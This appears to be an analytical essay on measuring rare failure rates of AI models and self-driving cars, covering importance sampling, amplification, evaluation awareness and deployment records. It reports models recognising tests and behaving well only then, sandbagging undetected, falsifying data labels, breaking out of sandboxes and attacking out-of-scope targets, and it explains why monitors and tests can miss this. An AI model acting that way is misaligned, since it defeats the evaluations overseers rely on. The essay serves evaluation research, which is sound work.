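Importance sampling works best when failures are concentrated in a few places. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means success 99.999 percent of the time), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found such concentration in school mathematics problems. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates by changing the names and numbers, and took the majority vote of several answers to each version. In one template, 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

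To find such values without running every version, they used the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw names and numbers at random, run the model, and note which versions fail.
2. Make the values that occur in failures more common, and draw again, for ten rounds in all.
3. Mix the resulting distribution with the original one, so that at least a tenth of the draws still come from the original.
4. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

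The mixing in step 3 protects the estimate against failures that the search missed. Such failures still appear in the sample at least a tenth as often as usual, and none counts for more than ten ordinary failures.

The method needed fewer trials than random sampling for the same precision, and the largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Across the 17 combinations of model and template that Kim and colleagues report at the highest number of votes, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold with a tenth of the draws from the original distribution, and the second largest was 17-fold. Reductions were small when failures were spread widely. Kim and colleagues checked the confidence intervals against a billion draws resampled from a stored pool of answers, so they tested the statistics but did not test the method on fresh answers.

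On one template, the three models' estimated failure rates ranged from 0.025 to 0.061 percent, at least 25 times the maximum for five-nines reliability. For combinations with no observed failures, Kim and colleagues give only the usual upper bound on the failure rate, about 5 in a million. The cross-entropy method requires at least one observed failure.

### Amplifying a failure and working back

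A tester can also change the model so that it fails more often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) do this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* by reversing the effect of safety training. They test Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they trained to write secure code. In their main example, the model should write code that always takes the same time to compare two secret tokens. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information.

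The method needs two versions of the model, one before the training (M) and one after (N). It combines their probabilities for each next token as follows:

log p(α) = log p(M) + α × [log p(M) − log p(N)] − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

At α = −1 this is the trained model and at 0 the original one. Above 0, it continues past the original model in the direction away from the training, and failures usually become more common. The procedure has three steps:

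1. **Amplify.** Generate responses at many values of α.
2. **Locate.** Without judging any of these responses, measure how far their distribution has moved from the original model's. Use this to choose a value of α where failures should be common but not yet close to levelling off.
3. **Estimate.** Generate 1,024 new responses at that value and judge them all. Use the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then follow a straight line back to the trained model.

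In the main example, the chosen α was 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 responses failed, or about 12 percent. The trained model is 5.5 steps away. If each step toward the trained model divided the failure rate by five, its estimated failure rate would be 12 percent divided by 5⁵·⁵, or about 1 in 58,000. If each step divided it by four, the estimate would be 3.4 times as high, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate.

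Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, some of which took 100,000 responses or more. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three of the count, down to failure rates of a few in 100,000. The comparison includes only models for which the direct count found at least five failures, so the method is unchecked where direct testing found none, which is where a developer would most want to use it.

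The same 1,024 responses also give an importance-sampling estimate, by reweighting each failure according to how likely the trained model is to produce it. This worked well on short expressions, where the model can fail in only one way. On longer pieces of code, it went badly wrong when the amplified failures did not resemble the rare ones:

| Task and version of the model | Failures per 100,000, by direct count | Share of those failures whose code also appeared under amplification | Straight-line estimate divided by count | Reweighted estimate divided by count |
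|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 12 | 0 percent | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File conversion, step 8 | 10 | 0 percent | 0.86 | 11 |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8 | 12 percent | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Key length, later version | 9 | 94 percent | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Encryption, earlier version | 390 | 90 percent | 5.03 | 1.32 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low because amplification produced none of the programs that made up the rare failures. The straight-line estimate was closer, perhaps partly by luck. In the file conversion task, Reichherzer and colleagues had trained the model to use a safe method of loading files, so amplification reverses that choice. But all the rare failures they counted used the safe method, and failed the benchmark only because the code did not catch an error. The estimate was therefore extrapolated from one fault and compared with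 the rate of another. It was close at step 8 but about eight times too low at step 9, and a developer without the direct counts could not have known which estimate was close.

In another task, more than half of the amplified responses failed, and the method gave no estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues already had the direct count when they added the rule that withholds an estimate in such cases. Without the rule, the method would have overestimated the failure rates of the two versions by factors of 11 and 71.

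### One prompt many times

Several of these methods sample many responses to the same prompt, which measures how often that prompt fails but gives little information about prompts outside the test. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, up to 100 times each.

Responses to one prompt form a cluster, so even 9,000 refusals from one model across 90 prompts would not count as 9,000 independent trials. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the refusals would count as only 90 trials, and the upper limit on the share of failing prompts would be about 3.3 percent rather than 0.03 percent. Broadwater's main results come from a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next token, so the effective number of independent trials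 is probably closer to 90 than to 9,000.

Broadwater compares this test with a conventional one that takes three responses to each of the same prompts. On the conventional test, two models, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, they failed 19.5 and 7.8 percent of the time. Under Broadwater's scoring rules, those failures correspond to scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times hides failures. Repetition does reveal prompts that fail only occasionally, but it can't explain the gap in scores, because the expected average is the same with three responses per prompt as with 100. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps how the judge scored the responses.

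The failure rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. Gemma produced harmful content 5.4 percent of the time. In most of its other failures, it steered away from a harmful request without explicitly refusing it.

### From a rate to failures at scale

Broadwater estimates how many failures these rates would produce in use by multiplying each rate by the number of queries. At 19.5 percent, Gemma would fail about 19,500 times in 100,000 queries. Broadwater describes this formula as assuming independent responses, but that assumption is unnecessary because an expected total is the sum of the separate expectations even when the trials depend on one another. The calculation does assume that the 100,000 queries have the same mix of requests as the 90 test prompts, and few services receive weapons, fraud and child abuse requests in equal numbers.

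The chance of having *no* failures does depend on independence. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses on average, and people use it 100,000 times:

| How the uses depend on one another | Expected failures | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 37 percent |
| Groups of 100 that share an outcome | 1 | 99 percent |
| All share one outcome | 1 | 99.999 percent |

In the middle row, failures come in bursts of a hundred, as they might if a prompt that causes the failure spread among users. The developer needs the expected number of failures if each does a similar amount of harm. But if a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer needs the probability that none occurs, and must justify an assumption about how failures depend on each other to calculate it.

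Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure from each query's elicitation probability, as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ). The formula allows some queries to be more dangerous than others, but it counts only one response to each. An attacker can send the same query repeatedly. If a query produces a harmful response a third of the time, the chance of at least one harmful response in ten attempts is about 98 percent.

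### Failures of an unseen kind

All of these methods start with a defined failure, such as a certain token, a sentence about a certain chemical, a wrong answer or insecure code. They can support a claim about how often *that* failure occurs, even if the unmodified model never produced it during testing. The strength of this support depends on how often the method has been right in similar cases. A record of 37 out of 41 estimates within a factor of three is useful evidence for short pieces of code from a small model, but much weaker evidence for an agent's behaviour over a long task.

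The likelihood ratio is usually close to 1 for a kind of failure that nobody has seen. If the sample contains no queries in the cipher from the earlier example, the line through the ten worst queries is the same whether or not the model obeys such queries. Similarly, if amplification finds only one fault, the estimate is the same whether or not the model has a second.

If 1,024 independent, ordinary trials of the unmodified model produce no failures, that limits the total failure rate to about 0.29 percent, counting every kind of failure the judge can recognise. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 for one known fault is nearly 300 times lower, but it doesn't lower the limit on the total. A developer who has both should report them as separate claims.

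Activation extrapolation needs no example of a failing input. Wu and Hilton suggest applying such methods to a distribution of inputs broad enough to include, with some probability, anything the model might meet in use, which might catch a failure whose trigger nobody has imagined. The developer would still have to define the harmful outcome precisely and justify assuming independence for inputs unlike any in the sample. So far, researchers have tested the idea only on single-token outputs from models with at most four layers.

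## Models that recognise a test

A model may fail only in a rare language or a cipher, which a tester could in principle include. It may also fail only when nobody is testing it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that somebody is testing it. Researchers call it *verbalised* if the model mentions it in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is a realistic case of Goodman's problem, because the tests it passes are consistent with both "safe" and "safe when tested".

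### One cause for every pass

Suppose the alternative to "never fails" is a model that always refuses when it recognises a test and otherwise gives dangerous help in 1 percent of cases. If it recognises none of the tests, the 520 refusals have a likelihood ratio of 186 in favour of "never fails", as before.

If it recognises each prompt separately with probability 0.9, it fails on only 0.1 percent of test prompts (0.1 × 0.01) and has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520. But the prompts may share something that gives the test away, so that the model recognises either all of them or none. Its chance of a clean result is then

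0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99⁵²⁰

or just over 90 percent.

| How the rival recognises the test | Chance that it passes all 520 | Likelihood ratio for "never fails", 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio, 5,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5 percent | 186 | about 5 × 10²² |
| Each prompt separately, with probability 0.9 | 59 percent | 1.7 | 182 |
| The whole test together, with probability 0.9 | 90 percent | 1.1 | 1.1 |

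If the rival model recognises each prompt separately, a developer can compensate by using ten times as many prompts. But if it recognises the whole test at once, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, however many prompts the developer uses. In general, the limit is 1/r, where r is the probability that the rival model recognises the whole test and passes for that reason.

Ordinary clustering weakens the evidence less than recognition does. If prompts from one template tend to share an outcome, the developer can write more templates, and a model that fails 1 percent of the time will still average 5.2 failures in 520 prompts. Recognition lowers that average to about 0.5, whether the model recognises prompts separately or together. An effective sample size can't correct for this, because it adjusts the precision of the observed failure rate, not the rate itself. New templates don't help either if they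 share the cues that revealed the test. Even ten different suites, each recognised as a whole with probability 0.9 and independently of the others, would have a combined ratio of only 2.9.

### How well models tell tests from use

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) found leading models recognise evaluations more often than they would by chance. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for the distinction between tests and real use inside six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity across the pairs to get a direction, which they could use to score how test-like any other prompt was.

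They then compared questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with messages from real users. At the best layer of each model, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like than a random user message over 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At some other layers, the score did worse than guessing. Benchmark questions also differ from user messages in style and subject, which may partly explain the scores.

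The models rarely mentioned being tested. An automated judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's 3,000 answers to MASK questions. The questions that looked most test-like in a model's internal representations didn't reliably draw the most mentions. The correlation between internal test-likeness and mentions never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the models it was no higher than for randomly chosen directions in those representations. A developer therefore can't use how often a model mentions being tested to estimate how often it recognises a test.

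*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found almost no verbalised awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the surrounding scenario was realistic. If that holds generally, a developer gains little by adding convincing company emails to an implausible request.

Models can also come to recognise tests more often during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study with OpenAI in September 2025 in which test awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. A developer who checked for awareness in an early version of a model therefore has to check again before release.

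### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo, which tested a near-final version of the model in six artificial environments. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent.

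In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. If those further runs were independent and resembled real use, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.015 percent. But Apollo thinks the low rates of misbehaviour in these tests are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model was so often aware of being tested and the testing period was so short. Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside evaluator had earlier declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because of such awareness.

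If a model recognised exactly 50.6 percent of prompts as tests, each separately, 520 refusals would still favour "never fails" over "fails 1 percent of the time" by a factor of about 13, so verbalised awareness alone would not justify so much caution. The greater danger is that a model recognises the whole test without saying so.

Anthropic also tries to measure whether awareness of a test affects a model's choices. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The blogger cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6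 or higher, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The choice could be harmless, such as remarking that a scenario looks artificial.

The omission matters when interpreting another of Anthropic's results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Awareness of being tested rose between the two models while misbehaviour fell, as one would expect if the newer model were better at recognising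 tests. But Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 and broke out in 3.3 percent of scenarios. Awareness as scored in the audits therefore doesn't explain the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, although their awareness may have been different in the sandbox scenarios.

Measures of evaluation awareness don't always agree. Anthropic found more verbalised awareness in Opus 4.8 than in recent predecessors, but results from Petri, its automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

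### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) looked for a *compliance gap*, a difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reports that they found a gap above 1 percent in only five of 25 models.

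Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted statements about being tested into the written reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this had at most small effects on the models' answers. In the study by Apollo and OpenAI, however, the same kind of editing changed how often models took covert actions. The results may differ because the researchers used different models and tasks. Editing the text also leaves any unspoken recognition in place, so recognising a test could still strongly affect a model's answers even if editing these statements has little effect.

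Comparisons without any editing are harder to interpret. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models refuse more often in responses where they verbalise awareness of being tested, whether they take the prompt for a test of their abilities or of their safety. This is only a correlation, and awareness is much more common on some prompts than on others. A crude request for a nerve agent recipe is easy to recognise as a test and easy to refuse, so awareness and refusal would occur together even if neither caused the other.

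Researchers can get better evidence about the cause by *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity inside a model while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, describes one such experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. For some of these features, the model then said much less often that it was being tested, and it showed more misaligned behaviour. This is what one would expect if recognising the test had been reducing that behaviour.

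Anthropic's later results for Claude Mythos Preview are less clear. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the system card, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without steering. Across the six steering conditions, more awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour, the reverse of the pattern in Sonnet 4.5.

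A model that recognises a test may behave worse because it has less reason to be careful in an environment it takes to be fake. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour in different directions in different models. The UK AI Security Institute saw the same problem when it tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often noted that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation.

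The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are simulated, the 60 failures are much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

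### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of ability may do badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. This weakens "cannot" claims just as recognition weakens "never" claims. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This result shows that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

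Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a 40 percent chance that it has the ability and tries its best on tests, and a 10 percent chance that it has the ability and hides it in every test. The developer runs a test that would reveal the ability 95 percent of the time in a model that tries, and it finds nothing. The developer's confidence that the ability is absent should rise to 81 percent, but more tests of the same kind can never raise it above 83 percent. Using a model known to have the ability as a positive control doesn't remove this limit if that model shows the ability openly, because the developer needs to know whether the test would detect a model that hides it.

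### Observations that still discriminate

A test is more informative when the model is less likely to recognise it. If the chance that the 1 percent rival recognises the whole test falls from 90 to 10 percent, 520 refusals give a likelihood ratio of 9.5. At 90 percent, no number of refusals could give a ratio that high.

Building a test from real traffic can lower the chance that a model recognises it. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent) for serious misbehaviour.

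To check realism, OpenAI showed a judge the original turn and Astra's replayed one and asked which was real. The judge chose the replay 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Some of that difference may come from the models themselves, because several older models produced the original traffic. OpenAI therefore considers the judge's choices more informative, though a judge's failure to spot a replay doesn't show that Astra would also fail.

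When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had verbalised awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Verbalised awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but Astra may have recognised other tests without saying so, and the exclusion can't remove those. The 34 flags rule out the most extreme alternative explanation, that Astra recognises every replay and always behaves well as a result, whereas zero flags would have been consistent with it.

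Testers can measure the effect of recognition directly by giving the model paired prompts, two versions that differ only in signs of testing. Without the pairing, they couldn't tell whether a difference in failures came from those signs or from the content of the prompts. If a model fails on 1 percent of realistic prompts and never on the versions with signs of testing, 520 pairs will produce about five in which the model fails only on the realistic version. If the signs made no difference, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that the failure was on the realistic version in all five mismatched pairs.

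If a model always passes both the realistic version of a test and the version with obvious signs of testing, comparing them is less informative. The model may be safe, or it may have recognised the realistic version as a test too. Adding obvious signs of testing shows whether a model responds to them, but a claim about safety in real use depends on how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

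Measurements inside the model can help separate those two possibilities. If the model starts failing when its awareness of the test is suppressed, its earlier passes probably depended on that awareness. If it still passes, the result supports the safety claim to the extent that the suppression worked. In the running example, a method that removed recognition of the whole test seven times in ten would lower the rival's chance of recognising it from 90 to 27 percent and raise the likelihood ratio of 520 refusals from 1.1 to 3.7.

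Strong steering can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from one of their models at some settings, and a tester might count these as refusals. A model may also still recognise a test after steering has stopped it from mentioning the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trains a model to leave a marker whenever it takes a prompt for a test, while its written reasoning doesn't mention the test. To check a method that detects recognition from readings inside the model, researchers can compare the readings with the markers, prompt by prompt, and count how many recognised tests the method misses.

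## Records and incidents from systems in use

A record of real use avoids two problems that weaken tests. Its cases come from the deployment distribution by definition, and there is no test for the model to recognise, although it may wrongly suspect one. But the record covers only past use, and its accuracy depends on how well someone counted both the failures and the uses.

Self-driving cars have the best records of this kind, because serious crashes are hard to overlook and miles are easy to count.

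### How many miles would be enough

In a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet with the same rate has a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a fleet that does cover that distance without one supports parity at 95 percent confidence. (This is the rule of three, with miles as the trials.)

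| What the driving has to show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

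At the mileage in the last row, the fleet has an 80 percent chance of showing its improvement. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving before release.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes fewer miles if the fleet is much safer. If it causes 80 percent fewer failures, an exact calculation puts the distance needed at about 8 million miles for injuries and 580 million for deaths. Kalra and Paddock call the human rate a moving target because it also changes. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

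### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is just short of the 275 million miles without a death needed to support a claim that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of one in September 2025, fell into the road, and was hit by another car. If that is the only death, the upper limit on Waymo's fatality rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Supporting the claim would then take about 435 million miles with no second death.

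If we excluded that death because the Waymo vehicle apparently did little to cause it, we would also have to exclude similar deaths from the human figure, which includes every driver who was hit from behind. The human figure also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is not a close match for a city taxi service.

Waymo's evidence about injuries is much stronger. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 82 percent fewer with any injury. These percentages imply 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and 183 injury crashes where they would have had about 1,024.

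The method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports the main results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections. Kusano and Scanlon also wrote several of the papers behind Waymo's own published figures, so an outside check would be useful.

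The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Self-driving companies have to report minor contacts that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers had to decide which crashes to count. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, they counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police, which were 22 percent of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. If that share holds for Waymo alone, counting every reported contact would have given about 5.8 crashes per million miles, and Waymo would have looked worse than human drivers.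 The researchers' choice seems right, but the result depends on which crashes they counted.

A crash rate also depends on the unit counted. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. In a collision with a self-driving car, the other car is usually from outside the fleet, so the crash adds one vehicle to the fleet's count. Waymo points out that comparing this count with the human rate of crashes, rather than of crashed vehicles, would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

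### Chosen cities, changing software and shared faults

Kalra and Paddock's figures are for cars that can drive anywhere, while Waymo chooses where it operates. Its comparison with human drivers covers five metropolitan areas, none with much snow, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. Waymo adjusts that benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

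The total also hides how little evidence there is for some of the cities. These are the figures for crashes with a serious injury or a death, again worked back from Waymo's published rates:

| Area | Million miles | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | negligible |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.004 percent |
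| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08 percent |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3 percent |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15 percent |

Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Atlanta figure is weak evidence because human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of the same clean record. More than half of the expected crashes come from San Francisco, so the overall reduction of 95 percent largely reflects driving in that city. In July 2026 Waymo said it was about to start driving without a human specialist in Denver, where it snows, but these records give little evidence about driving in snow.

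The software changes too. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and its pattern of use stay the same. Neither assumption holds for Waymo. About 79 percent of its miles came after the period that Kusano and colleagues studied, and the company is now adapting the sixth generation of its driving system to a new vehicle. Results from the 271.3 million miles are therefore an average over many releases, and the current release may be better or worse than that average.

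A new release can build its own record on injury crashes faster than on serious crashes. Over the release's first 10 million miles, human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes and earlier releases about 7, so a release that had become as dangerous as human drivers would soon be noticeable. Human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, so a release as dangerous as they are would have a 12 percent chance of having none. Waymo uses its safety framework, not the mileage record, to decide separately whether each release is safe enough. It describes the crash comparison as a retrospective check.

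Cars running the same software release share its faults. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. According to federal data, no Waymo vehicle in Phoenix had been in a crash related to freeway construction. Counting such crashes in Phoenix would therefore not have revealed the problem, and adding more cars with the same software would not have helped unless they drove through more construction sites.

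Rare conditions matter more when systems share a fault, because the failures come in bursts that a record can easily miss. If a citywide power cut happened once every five years on average and caused 50 serious crashes in a vehicle fleet each time, a one-year record would have an 82 percent chance of including none of those crashes.

Dependence weakens Waymo's result for ordinary injuries much less. If its 183 injury crashes were independent, the reduction compared with human drivers would be between about 79 and 85 percent. If they came in groups of five with a common cause, the range would widen to between 76 and 88 percent. Even strong clustering wouldn't reverse the result, because the difference is so large and there are so many crashes to count, but a record with no failures doesn't have this protection against dependence.

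### Language models in use

Nobody counts harmful answers from language models the way police and regulators count car crashes. Even crash counts are incomplete. Waymo cites a federal estimate that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes. Someone who gets dangerous help from a language model usually wanted it, and so has no reason to report it. Developers therefore have to find harmful answers themselves, usually with an automated monitor that flags suspicious conversations for people to read.

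Suppose a monitor checks 10 million independent turns and reviewers confirm no failures among those it flags. If the monitor catches 80 percent of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 3/(0.8 × 10 million), or about 1 in 2.7 million. If it catches 20 percent, the limit is four times as high. The developer can estimate the monitor's catch rate by planting failures, if these resemble real ones. False alarms add to the reviewers' work. If the monitor wrongly flags one in every thousand turns, they have 10,000 extra turns to read.

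OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, described earlier, comes closest to a published failure rate from real traffic. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's final turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The tasks are realistic because employees actually set them, but three features limit what the rates show.

The trial tested Astra on only one turn of each conversation. Older models had written the earlier turns, so the trial could not detect failures that develop over many of Astra's own steps, which is how an agent might well fail in use. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, who probably send fewer malicious requests than the public does and more tasks about building AI. The number of real failures could also be smaller than the number the monitor flagged, if some flags were false alarms, or larger, if the monitor missed some failures.

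Clustering also affects the comparison between the two models. If the flags were independent and no task was flagged for both models, a difference as large as 34 against 73 would arise by chance in about 0.02 percent of comparisons between equally safe models. If the flags came in groups of five, perhaps because one employee gave the agent many similar tasks, it would arise in about 9 percent. The improvement is probably real, but a reader can't tell how strongly the 107 flags support it without knowing how many separate situations they came from.

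### Safe because earlier versions were

Developers sometimes argue that a new model is probably safe because earlier ones were used for years without serious trouble. This argument has some force because the same company built the earlier models, often with similar data and methods, and their record comes from real users. But that record can support a claim about the new model's safety only to the extent that nothing relevant has changed.

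Suppose a developer is certain that the old version of a system is safe. The developer thinks there is a 95 percent chance that an update changes nothing relevant to safety, and that if something relevant does change, the new version is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The probability that the new version is safe is then 97.5 percent, and a longer record for the old version can't raise it. After 20 such updates, the chance that nothing relevant has changed is only 36 percent, and the probability of safety is 68 percent. To raise that probability, the developer needs evidence about the latest version.

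Failure rates can differ greatly between neighbouring versions of a system. In Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, the rate fell from 21 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 to 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. The same development method could presumably produce a rise as well.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have even less control. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update the model without notice, so a company that assesses one configuration may not be able to keep it fixed. If the 520 refusals in the running example came from last month's model, the system that produced them may no longer be in use.

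Lee and colleagues also describe arguments of the form "no worse than baseline", in which the baseline is often a system that nobody certified. Kalra and Paddock mention a statistical test of this kind for cars, which checks whether a fleet is at most slightly worse than human drivers. Such a test can require fewer miles, but it becomes risky when a developer repeatedly compares each new version with the previous one. If each version may be up to 10 percent worse than the last, the failure rate after ten updates could be 2.6 times the original even though every version passes. Comparing each version with the same fixed standard avoids this.

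The more useful evidence across versions is a direct comparison on the same cases, as in OpenAI's replay. The developer can combine that comparison with the old version's record in use to roughly estimate the new version's failure rate, if the replayed cases resemble real use and the old version's failures were counted properly. The developer must still look separately for faults that only the new version has, since the average can improve even when a new kind of failure appears.

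### Rereading published test results

To weigh a developer's test results, a reader needs to know what the developer counted. Kaur reviewed nine public documents for this: OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's on Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 4, two of Google's on Gemini and two of Meta's on Llama. Across all nine, only one rate of harmful output came with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

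Kaur calls this review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately. The newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025, so the audit isn't evidence about what developers publish now.

The Claude 2 card discloses enough for a reader to estimate a failure rate, though only for prompts like those tested. Counting each of the 328 prompts as a trial, with four flagged, Kaur calculates a failure rate between 0.33 and 3.09 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

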